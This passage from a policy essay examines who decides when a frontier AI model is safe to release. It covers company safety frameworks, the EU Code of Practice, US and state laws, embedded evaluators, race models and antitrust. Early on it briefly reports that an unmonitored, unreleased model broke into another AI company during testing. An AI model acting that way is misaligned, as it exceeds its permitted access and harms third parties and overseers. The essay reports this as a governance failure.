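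The group considers whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It does this for three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, hacking, and speeding up AI research. The update that made GPT-4o flatter users would fall outside all three, however much harm it did.

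In 2026 an OpenAI model reached the framework's highest level, called Critical, for the first time. OpenAI is supposed to halt development at that level until it has specified strong enough safeguards, and it had expected to update the framework before any model got there. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the company announced a rewrite in August, after it concluded that its forthcoming Astra model might be Critical for hacking and after one of its unreleased models broke into another AI company, Hugging Face, during testing. Nobody had been monitoring the unreleased model, because OpenAI had underestimated what it could do.

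OpenAI put its largest training run on hold and paused other training for about two weeks. It also began requiring constant monitoring when it trains its most capable models, which takes about 20% more computing. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, rates Astra Critical under the existing framework and sets out the safeguards it needs. The model has since gone on sale.

The company evidently took the danger seriously, since 20% is a substantial cost. But the company itself defined Critical, judged whether Astra met the definition, and decided which safeguards would be enough. It is also unclear how well staffed that work was. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI insists that the team still exists.

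Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) lists dangerous capability levels. A model that reaches none of them automatically counts as an acceptable risk. If a model reaches one of the levels for misuse, Google can still release it after judging that safeguards have brought the remaining risk to "an acceptable level". It considers how well the safeguards work, how wide the release is and what other public models can already do.

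Google acknowledges that these assessments are partly subjective, and it wants safeguards to be proportionate, "thus balancing safety with innovation". That resembles Britain's test of reasonable practicability, but Google doesn't give even a rough disproportion factor. Its framework also lets "the appropriate governance function" approve low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers, without the usual assessment. A review of the policy, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls its governance section thin and its outside accountability limited.

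#### How the policies scored

In 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* graded twelve of these policies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would tolerate. Most policies used phrases such as "may consider" about drastic steps like pausing development, and the assessors found it unclear who made the final decision or could veto it.

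These scores have limitations. Aviation has had decades to write its rules, and the assessors graded what companies had written down, not what they did. Anthropic and Google have also revised their policies since then. It is fairly clear who decides at OpenAI and Anthropic, but the problem there is that hardly anyone can overrule the chief executive before a release.

The differences between companies are harder to excuse. A policy combining the best practices found anywhere in the industry would have scored 54% overall and 75% on governance, where the median was 20%. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors, which requires no scientific advance.

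#### Should companies decide?

A company knows far more than anyone else about its own model. It can also act within hours, as OpenAI did when it changed GPT-4o's instructions. Companies sometimes accept a loss without being ordered to, as Anthropic did with Fable 5's biology filter.

But the person who accepts the risk is also responsible for the company's revenue. Singhal (2026), in *The Conscience Fallacy*, objects that these policies leave "the party whose conduct is in question" to decide which risks are tolerable. The international standard ISO/IEC Guide 51 bases tolerable risk on the current values of society. In Singhal's view, AI companies have replaced those values with their own and now check only whether a model stays within limits they set, which is closer to security than to safety.

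The objection is correct about who sets the limit. It is little help in judging how well the safeguards work, and Singhal accepts that keeping a model away from dangerous tools can reduce real harm. But a company can follow its policy perfectly and still impose a risk that the people exposed to it would have refused.

Employees provide some accountability. At Anthropic, at least 200 of them see the unredacted Risk Reports, and staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously. These checks help if the company breaks its rules, but they don't address rules that permit too much.

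### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires the makers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce *systemic risks*, meaning harms large enough to affect society as a whole. Most big developers have chosen to show compliance by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

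Under the safety chapter, the company that provides the model also decides whether to go ahead:

1. The provider identifies the systemic risks that the model could pose.
2. It writes acceptance criteria for each risk, normally measurable levels of capability, including at least one that the model has not reached.
3. It compares the model with the criteria, leaving a safety margin in case the tests are wrong or the safeguards work less well than expected.
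4. If a risk is unacceptable, the provider adds safeguards, restricts the model or keeps it off the market, and then assesses it again.
5. It sends the Commission's AI Office a report that explains why it found the risks acceptable and under what conditions that would change.

Suppose a provider decides that a model needs stronger safeguards once it can solve 40% of a set of laboratory problems. With a margin of 10 points, a model that solves 32% already needs them. The margin is useful because the test may underestimate what the model can do. But the provider chose the problems, the threshold and the margin, and the Code sets no numerical maximum for any risk.

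#### "Similarly safe or safer" models

The Code does include one comparison between models. For a particular risk, a provider may class a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference is usually an earlier model that went through the whole process with an acceptable result, and the provider must know its design, abilities and safeguards well. The new model then has to meet three conditions:

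- The provider foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor gains that don't materially add to the risk.
- The provider knows of no other difference that is likely to increase the risk.

A model that qualifies for a systemic risk doesn't need an independent external evaluation for that risk. If it qualifies for every systemic risk, the provider can also skip the regular six-monthly updates to its report.

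In the worked example, suppose the incidents counted as a systemic risk and the full version had already gone through the whole process. The safer version is slightly weaker and causes fewer incidents, so it would probably qualify for release with less work. If the safer version had gone through the process first, the full version would not qualify, because it causes four times as many incidents.

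The rule therefore gives safer versions a small advantage but doesn't require anyone to use them. A provider that meets its own criteria can release the full version without mentioning that it has a safer one.

#### What the AI Office can do

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties through the AI Office since 2 August 2026. The AI Act lets it demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and make a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission can also require safeguards if its evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, and it can fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15m, whichever is higher. But a company doesn't need the AI Office's approval to release a model.

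For the company in the worked example, the largest possible fine would be 3% of its $1,000m annual sales, or $30m, which happens to be what it would lose in a year by selling the safer version. A company that thought it had a one-in-three chance of paying the full fine would count that as an expected loss of $10m and keep the full version. Losing the European market would be a much stronger threat. If a quarter of the company's sales were in Europe, withdrawing would cost it $250m a year in sales.

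The AI Office earns nothing from a release, and it answers to courts that have been willing to overrule the Commission, as they did over the lead pigments. But it learns about a model mainly from the provider's own report, and it may act too late, because it has to build a case while the model is already on sale and may soon be obsolete.

### The United States

President Trump's executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. But on 12 June, three days after Fable 5 launched, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5. OpenAI then limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*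 (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice.

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 stayed offline until 1 July, by which time Anthropic had added its filter against the Amazon researchers' technique. So the government kept a less restricted version off the market, and customers then got a safer one. No other government action described here comes as close to a necessity test.

The case for that change was weak, however, because less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities and the filter blocked harmless coding requests more often. A proper necessity test would have considered both facts before the order, but nobody outside the government can tell whether officials considered them. In November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release details of its testing framework.

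The government's main advantage over the AI Office is speed, and its power to order a model offline is a serious threat. If the company in the worked example had nothing else to sell, 19 days offline would cost it about $52m, while choosing the safer version would cost it $30m a year. It might well switch to the safer version to avoid such an order, if it knew what would trigger one. Officials may also know things about attackers that no company does.

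A decision without a published standard or reasons is hard to challenge and easy to misuse. The government also has a stake in these decisions, because it buys AI models and wants American companies to stay ahead of China's. An official who can take a product offline within days has a lot of leverage over a company that has displeased the president.

On 29 September, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with Trump. In December, Reuters reported the deadlines for six of them: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. They are to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. These deadlines concern how companies check themselves and don't set a limit on how much risk a model may carry.

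#### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report with each new frontier model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. It doesn't give the state power to approve releases. A company that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1m per violation, although *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that what counts as a violation is legally unclear.

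The company therefore mostly sets its own standard. It is hard to catch a developer breaking a promise that it "may consider" a pause, so the law could reward vague drafting. Singhal similarly complains that such laws reinforce companies' power to define acceptable risk instead of correcting it. Still, publishing the policies makes it easier to notice when a company weakens one, and a false statement about risk can now have legal consequences.

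New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 2027, with 72 hours to report an incident and fines of up to $3m for repeated violations. The bill the legislature first passed also prohibited releasing a model that would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", which would have given the state its own standard to enforce. Lawmakers dropped the prohibition when they brought the act closer to California's.

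### Evaluators inside the companies

In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees access similar to that of its own staff. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) compares them to the examiners who work permanently inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). All four work within an agreed scope and publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

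The comparison with banks slightly overstates METR's power. A bank examiner works for a regulator that can impose penalties, while METR can only tell the public or the company's managers that something is wrong.

Publicity can still have an effect. On 5 November METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It also found that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. Five days later, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The company said it based this conclusion on what it expected from future models, so METR's report may not have been the reason.

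Under the policy, Anthropic must send a Risk Report to at least one outside reviewer if the report covers models past the threshold and the public version leaves out information that a safety researcher would need to judge the risk. Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. That may be a good reason, but the redaction leaves the public relying on METR's word.

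Embedded evaluators probably have the best combination of knowledge and independence of anyone discussed here. They see much of what the company sees, and a launch doesn't earn them money. But they are there by the company's invitation, and a company that dislikes their findings can narrow the next agreement. An evaluator that expects to lose access after a harsh report has a reason to soften it. Evaluators also don't answer to voters or courts, which is tolerable while they only publish but would be a problem if they could block a product.

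### Does anyone have to consider a safer version?

None of the published rules requires a developer to compare its release with a safer version of the same model and justify the difference. They all use a different comparison.

| Who decides | What they compare the release with |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The benefits of the release and, in some cases, rivals' models |
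| OpenAI's chief executive | The company's definition of severe harm |
| Google DeepMind | Its capability levels and other public models |
| Signatories of the EU Code | Their own criteria, or an earlier reference model |
| The US government | No published standard |
| California and New York | The company's own published framework |

Most of these rules would also not cover the worked example, because its incidents are too small. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1bn in damage, in a single incident. That damage threshold is 125 times the cost of an $8m incident, and OpenAI's is at least 12,500 times the cost. The full version could go on sale despite causing four incidents a year, and the choice between the two versions would be an ordinary business decision, though victims could sue afterwards.

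Two existing procedures come close to requiring a safer version. OpenAI's advisory group can recommend "alternative deployment conditions", such as a more limited release, but the framework provides for this only when the group finds the proposed safeguards insufficient, so nobody has to mention a better option when the safeguards are barely sufficient. At Anthropic, an outside reviewer of a Risk Report must recommend ways to reduce the risks further, but the policy doesn't oblige the company to adopt them or explain why it hasn't.

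Anthropic could add the missing comparison without a new institution. It already has to explain in each Risk Report why the benefits justify the risks. It could also describe the safest version it seriously considered, what that version would have lost, and why the company rejected it. METR's staff could probably check whether Anthropic reported this honestly, since they can see internal work that isn't released.

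## When competitors do not accept the same loss

Which of two versions is better to deploy can depend on what other companies sell. Customers have nowhere better to go if every developer accepts a loss of 1.5 points, but if only one does, some of its customers leave. The same safer version then costs that developer more and may also prevent less harm.

### Two companies with the same choice

Suppose two identical companies each sell the worked example's full version and earn $1,000m a year. If only one switches to the safer version, it loses $30m, of which $20m goes to its rival, as in one of the product liability calculations. If both switch, customers have no reason to move, and each company loses only the remaining $10m.

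The figures below assume that each company also counts all the harm from its own incidents as a cost, which few companies would do. Each figure is revenue minus that harm.

| | B sells the full version | B sells the safer version |
|---|---|---|
| A sells the full version | A $968m, B $968m | A $988m, B $962m |
| A sells the safer version | A $962m, B $988m | A $982m, B $982m |

Each company would rather have $982m than $968m, so each would accept the safety cost if that bound the other to accept it too. But whatever B does, A makes $6m more by selling the full version, and the same is true of B. Without an agreement, both sell the full version. Game theorists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*.

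Let L be the loss from switching alone, S the part of it that goes to the rival, and G the avoided harm that the company counts. Rivalry makes a company drop the safer version when

L − S < G < L

Here that means a G between $10m and $30m, and $24m is in that range. A company that counted more than $30m of harm would switch alone. One that counted only $8m, a third of the harm, would refuse even if its rival switched, so competition would not be its real reason for refusing.

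A small change in liability makes cooperation much easier. Suppose a company pays an extra $10m in damages if it sells the riskier, full version while its rival sells the safer one, because injured people can point to the rival's design. It then earns $978m instead of $988m, which is less than the $982m it would earn by also selling the safer version. Each company will now keep the safer version as long as it trusts the other to do so. But if both start with the full version, neither gains by switching first.

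### Models of a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which *n* teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, and then causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's safe success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity.

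The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which no team gains by changing its own safety level alone. If nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, each team chooses

*s* = μ ÷ (*e* × *n*)

or full safety if that comes to more than 1. Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ = 1, when the range of capability equals what a team can gain by dropping every precaution, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

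| | Teams know no capabilities | Teams know their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

In this model of the race, less enmity between teams always makes the race safer, and having fewer teams usually does too. Surprisingly, teams' knowledge of their own and their rivals' capabilities makes it more dangerous, because teams take more risks when they know they are weak or that a rival is close. This is a reason to be somewhat careful about publishing how capable a new AI model is, but it doesn't count against publishing safety measures, because teams in the race model can't observe a rival's precautions and match them.

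The percentages are not forecasts, because the model has one race and one winner, while AI companies share a market and release new AI models every few months.

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, added the price of computing and an explicit safety tax. Each company divides the computing it buys between performance (X_p) and safety (X_s):

performance = B × X_p^β

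safety = A × X_s^α × performance^(−θ)

Safety here means the odds of avoiding a disaster, and a company's chance of winning is its share of total performance. The exponents α and β describe how quickly more computing improves safety and performance. If the safety tax, θ, is high, a more capable system is much harder to make safe.

When the companies are identical, more expensive computing makes the outcome safer only if θ is greater than α ÷ β. For example, if α = β = 0.5, doubling both kinds of spending multiplies the odds of safety by 2^(0.5 − 0.5θ). The odds fall by 16% if θ = 1.5, so cheaper computing makes the outcome less safe, but they rise by 19% if θ = 0.5.

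Jensen and colleagues also found that a very large subsidy to one company makes a disaster very unlikely, because the company gets so far ahead that it can afford to spend on safety. A smaller subsidy can make a disaster more likely, even when it goes to a somewhat more cautious company, because rivals may cut corners to keep up. This is a warning for anyone who wants to help the most responsible developer win. The group checked these results numerically at many settings but did not prove them, and the result about large subsidies assumes that companies care about winning and not about getting powerful AI sooner.

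### Safety policies that depend on rivals

OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety policies both have provisions about competitors. Under its April 2025 framework, OpenAI may lower its safeguards for a dangerous ability if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has built or released a comparably dangerous system without comparable protection. OpenAI must first judge that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm", and it must announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. If the other developer sold a version with four incidents a year, the last condition would permit OpenAI to sell one with three.

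The framework also lets rivals influence decisions in a less visible way. Whenever OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", and none of the three conditions applies to that judgement.

Anthropic dropped its earlier commitment to pause in February 2026, in version 3.0 of its policy. It argued that if one careful developer paused and others did not, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Its remaining commitments to delay cover only *highly capable* models, roughly those that could dramatically speed up AI research. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force from July, describes three situations:

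- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. This lasts "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.
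- If a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

None of these commitments covers a close race against a company with weak safeguards, which is when a commitment would matter most. An April amendment clarified that Anthropic may still pause whenever it thinks that appropriate, but the amendment does not commit it to pausing. The commitments may already apply, because in November Anthropic said it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress.

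The second commitment is close to a promise to choose the safer version if the other company does. If two companies both made it, they could settle on the safer version, or they could both keep the full one while each waited for the other to supply strong evidence.

In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the Anthropic employee who led the rewrite defends it by arguing that a company can spend years unable to show either that its models are safe or that they are dangerous. In May 2025 Anthropic strengthened its safeguards against weapons misuse because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. Nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A company that stopped alone in such a period would probably seem to be raising a false alarm.

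That point about pausing is fair, but the rewrite also moved away from a useful safeguard in METR's original proposal for such policies. METR would have let a developer continue if others rushed ahead, provided it told its employees, its board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe. A developer gives up much less by admitting this than by pausing, and the admission warns people who could act. The employee would now tone down that language, partly because the evidence is rarely clear. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders thought Anthropic had simply broken its word.

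### The marginal-risk argument

Both policies rely on *marginal risk*, the risk that a release adds to what already exists. If other models offer the same dangerous help, withholding one more prevents little harm. For example, Anthropic found that weaker models could identify the same software vulnerabilities as Fable 5.

But each company can use the argument. When both companies in the payoff table sell the full version, there are eight incidents a year. Suppose one company switches alone and stops three attackers, but two of them turn to the rival's model and succeed there. The total falls only to seven, so the company gives up $30m to prevent $8m of harm. Its rival makes the same calculation, and neither switches. If both did, the total would fall to two, which would avoid $48m of harm for a combined loss of $20m.

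The first company to switch to the safer model prevents one incident, and the second prevents five. Each company refuses to switch because it calculates the benefit as if it would be the first.

Small additions to risk also accumulate. If each of ten releases adds 5% to the existing risk, none of them looks alarming, but together they raise it by 63%. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival slows this process but does not stop it, because a third company can use OpenAI's lowered safeguards as its baseline.

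The argument is strongest when nobody can withdraw the other model, for example because anyone can download its parameters. It is much weaker when the company that owns the other model could still withdraw it and is making the same argument. A regulator could ask for estimates of both the harm that a company would prevent by acting alone and the harm that all companies in its position would prevent by acting together.

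### Anthropic's delays in November 2026

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company wanted time to improve alignment and protect the model's parameters from theft. It was also moving more than 100 employees from model-building teams to safety and security work. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, and that the delay could last longer if progress by January was unsatisfactory.

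Anthropic had separately paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. Amodei wrote that the filters "were not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). This is the step most like the choice between two versions, because customers keep the older models in the meantime. It also resembles Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos in the spring.

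The training delay may slow dangerous capabilities very little. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates a median delay of two to three days for those capabilities, although he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Anthropic's other research continues during the six weeks.

A third measure, which could matter more, is Anthropic's experiment of waiting 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on more capable ones. Lifland expects that continuing this practice would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same forecasting model and found that a 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 37 days. The effect is limited because researchers keep using the previous model, which is only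 slightly worse. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calls the offer inadequate.

These forecasts all come from one model of a process nobody has observed, so there is little reason to trust the exact numbers. They also measure only lost time, and six weeks of security work could be worth a lot if it stops a theft, even if the next model's dangerous abilities arrive on almost the same day.

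Anthropic's shares, which had started trading earlier that month, rose by roughly 7% when the market opened after the announcement. This is some evidence against the idea that investors punish any company that slows down. But investors may have expected the delay to cost almost nothing, or welcomed reassurance after a weekend of rumours that Anthropic had found ways to defeat encryption. We can't tell which explanation is right from one morning's share price.

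### The "race to the top"

Amodei has long argued that a careful company at the frontier can get its competitors to adopt better safety practices. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. He says those companies then become much more interested in those practices, and that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. He admits that this works better for the leading company, and that leading also speeds up the whole field.

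Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic thereby draws its rivals into two races, one towards safer practices and one towards superintelligence. If even the best current practices are inadequate, as he believes, the gain in safety does not justify the race to superintelligence. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race it asked to slow, and was preparing to sell shares. More than 100 people protested outside its headquarters on the day those shares began trading.

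The claim is plausible for practices that help with recruitment and don't drive customers away. OpenAI announced its embedded evaluators a month after Anthropic did, although the White House Accord had also encouraged such steps. The claim is less plausible for safeguards that annoy users. By Amodei's account, rivals have promoted their own models by pointing to Anthropic's filters, so competition can also push companies toward weaker safeguards.

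### What a common minimum standard would change

If a law required both companies in the payoff table to sell the safer version, neither could take the other's customers by refusing. Each would lose $10m instead of $30m, so the safer version would pass an ordinary cost-benefit test that it fails when only one company sells it.

Amodei's proposed legislation would create such a minimum. It would require:

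- risk assessments whenever a company starts to train a new frontier model or use one internally
- testing by the government or by organisations it licenses
- embedded evaluators at every frontier company
- a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model can help to improve its successors
- some way of slowing the frontier as a whole

Amodei would rather block models whose safeguards have not kept up with their abilities than limit the computing power that companies use for AI research. Lifland prefers the limit on computing power. Amodei also wants the government to be able to block releases through a defined process, states to be free to set stricter rules in most areas, and companies to remain liable for harm even if they follow the rules.

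A standard needs penalties large enough to deter violations. A company that ignored harm to others would gain $30m a year if it were the only one to break the standard. If regulators caught half of all violations, the fine would have to exceed $60m, twice the EU's maximum for a company of this size.

The standard also has to cover most of the market. If foreign companies took another $5m of business from each of the two, the loss would be $15m, still below the $24m of avoided harm. If they took more than $14m from each, the safer version would fail the test again. The Internet Governance Project, a research group that opposes a pause in AI development, argues that every state and company "would have a strong incentive to defect from a moratorium". A minimum standard is less restrictive than a moratorium because companies can keep selling, but it creates the same incentive to defect. In *Pacing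 the Frontier* (July 2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for slowing frontier AI development.

A shared rule also spreads any mistake in it to every company. Biologists blocked by Fable 5 could try another company's model, but not if every company had to use the same clumsy filter. A common standard should therefore probably specify how much protection a filter must provide and let each company design its own.

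### The antitrust problem

Companies could try to reach the bottom right-hand corner of the table by agreement, without waiting for a law. American antitrust law makes that risky, because it forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade.

After Amodei called for a slower pace in September 2026, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX responded favourably, Karpf reports. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one.

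The subscribers have to show that the companies made an agreement. A company may slow down on its own and say it hopes others will follow, so public statements alone look like weak evidence. If the companies did make a deal, though, good intentions might not make it legal. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe work, and the Supreme Court rejected that defence.

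Courts have reason to be suspicious of an agreement between competitors to sell safer models, because to customers it can look much like an agreement to save money by selling worse ones. In both cases, customers get a less capable model and can't switch to a better one. The companies' internal comparisons of the safer and more capable versions would help a court tell which kind of agreement they had made.

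A law that imposes the standard avoids most of this problem, and competitors are generally allowed to lobby for one together. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce in *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal antitrust exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance could make it legally safer for companies to share test methods or warn each other about jailbreaks, but it would give much less protection to an agreement to hold back their best models.
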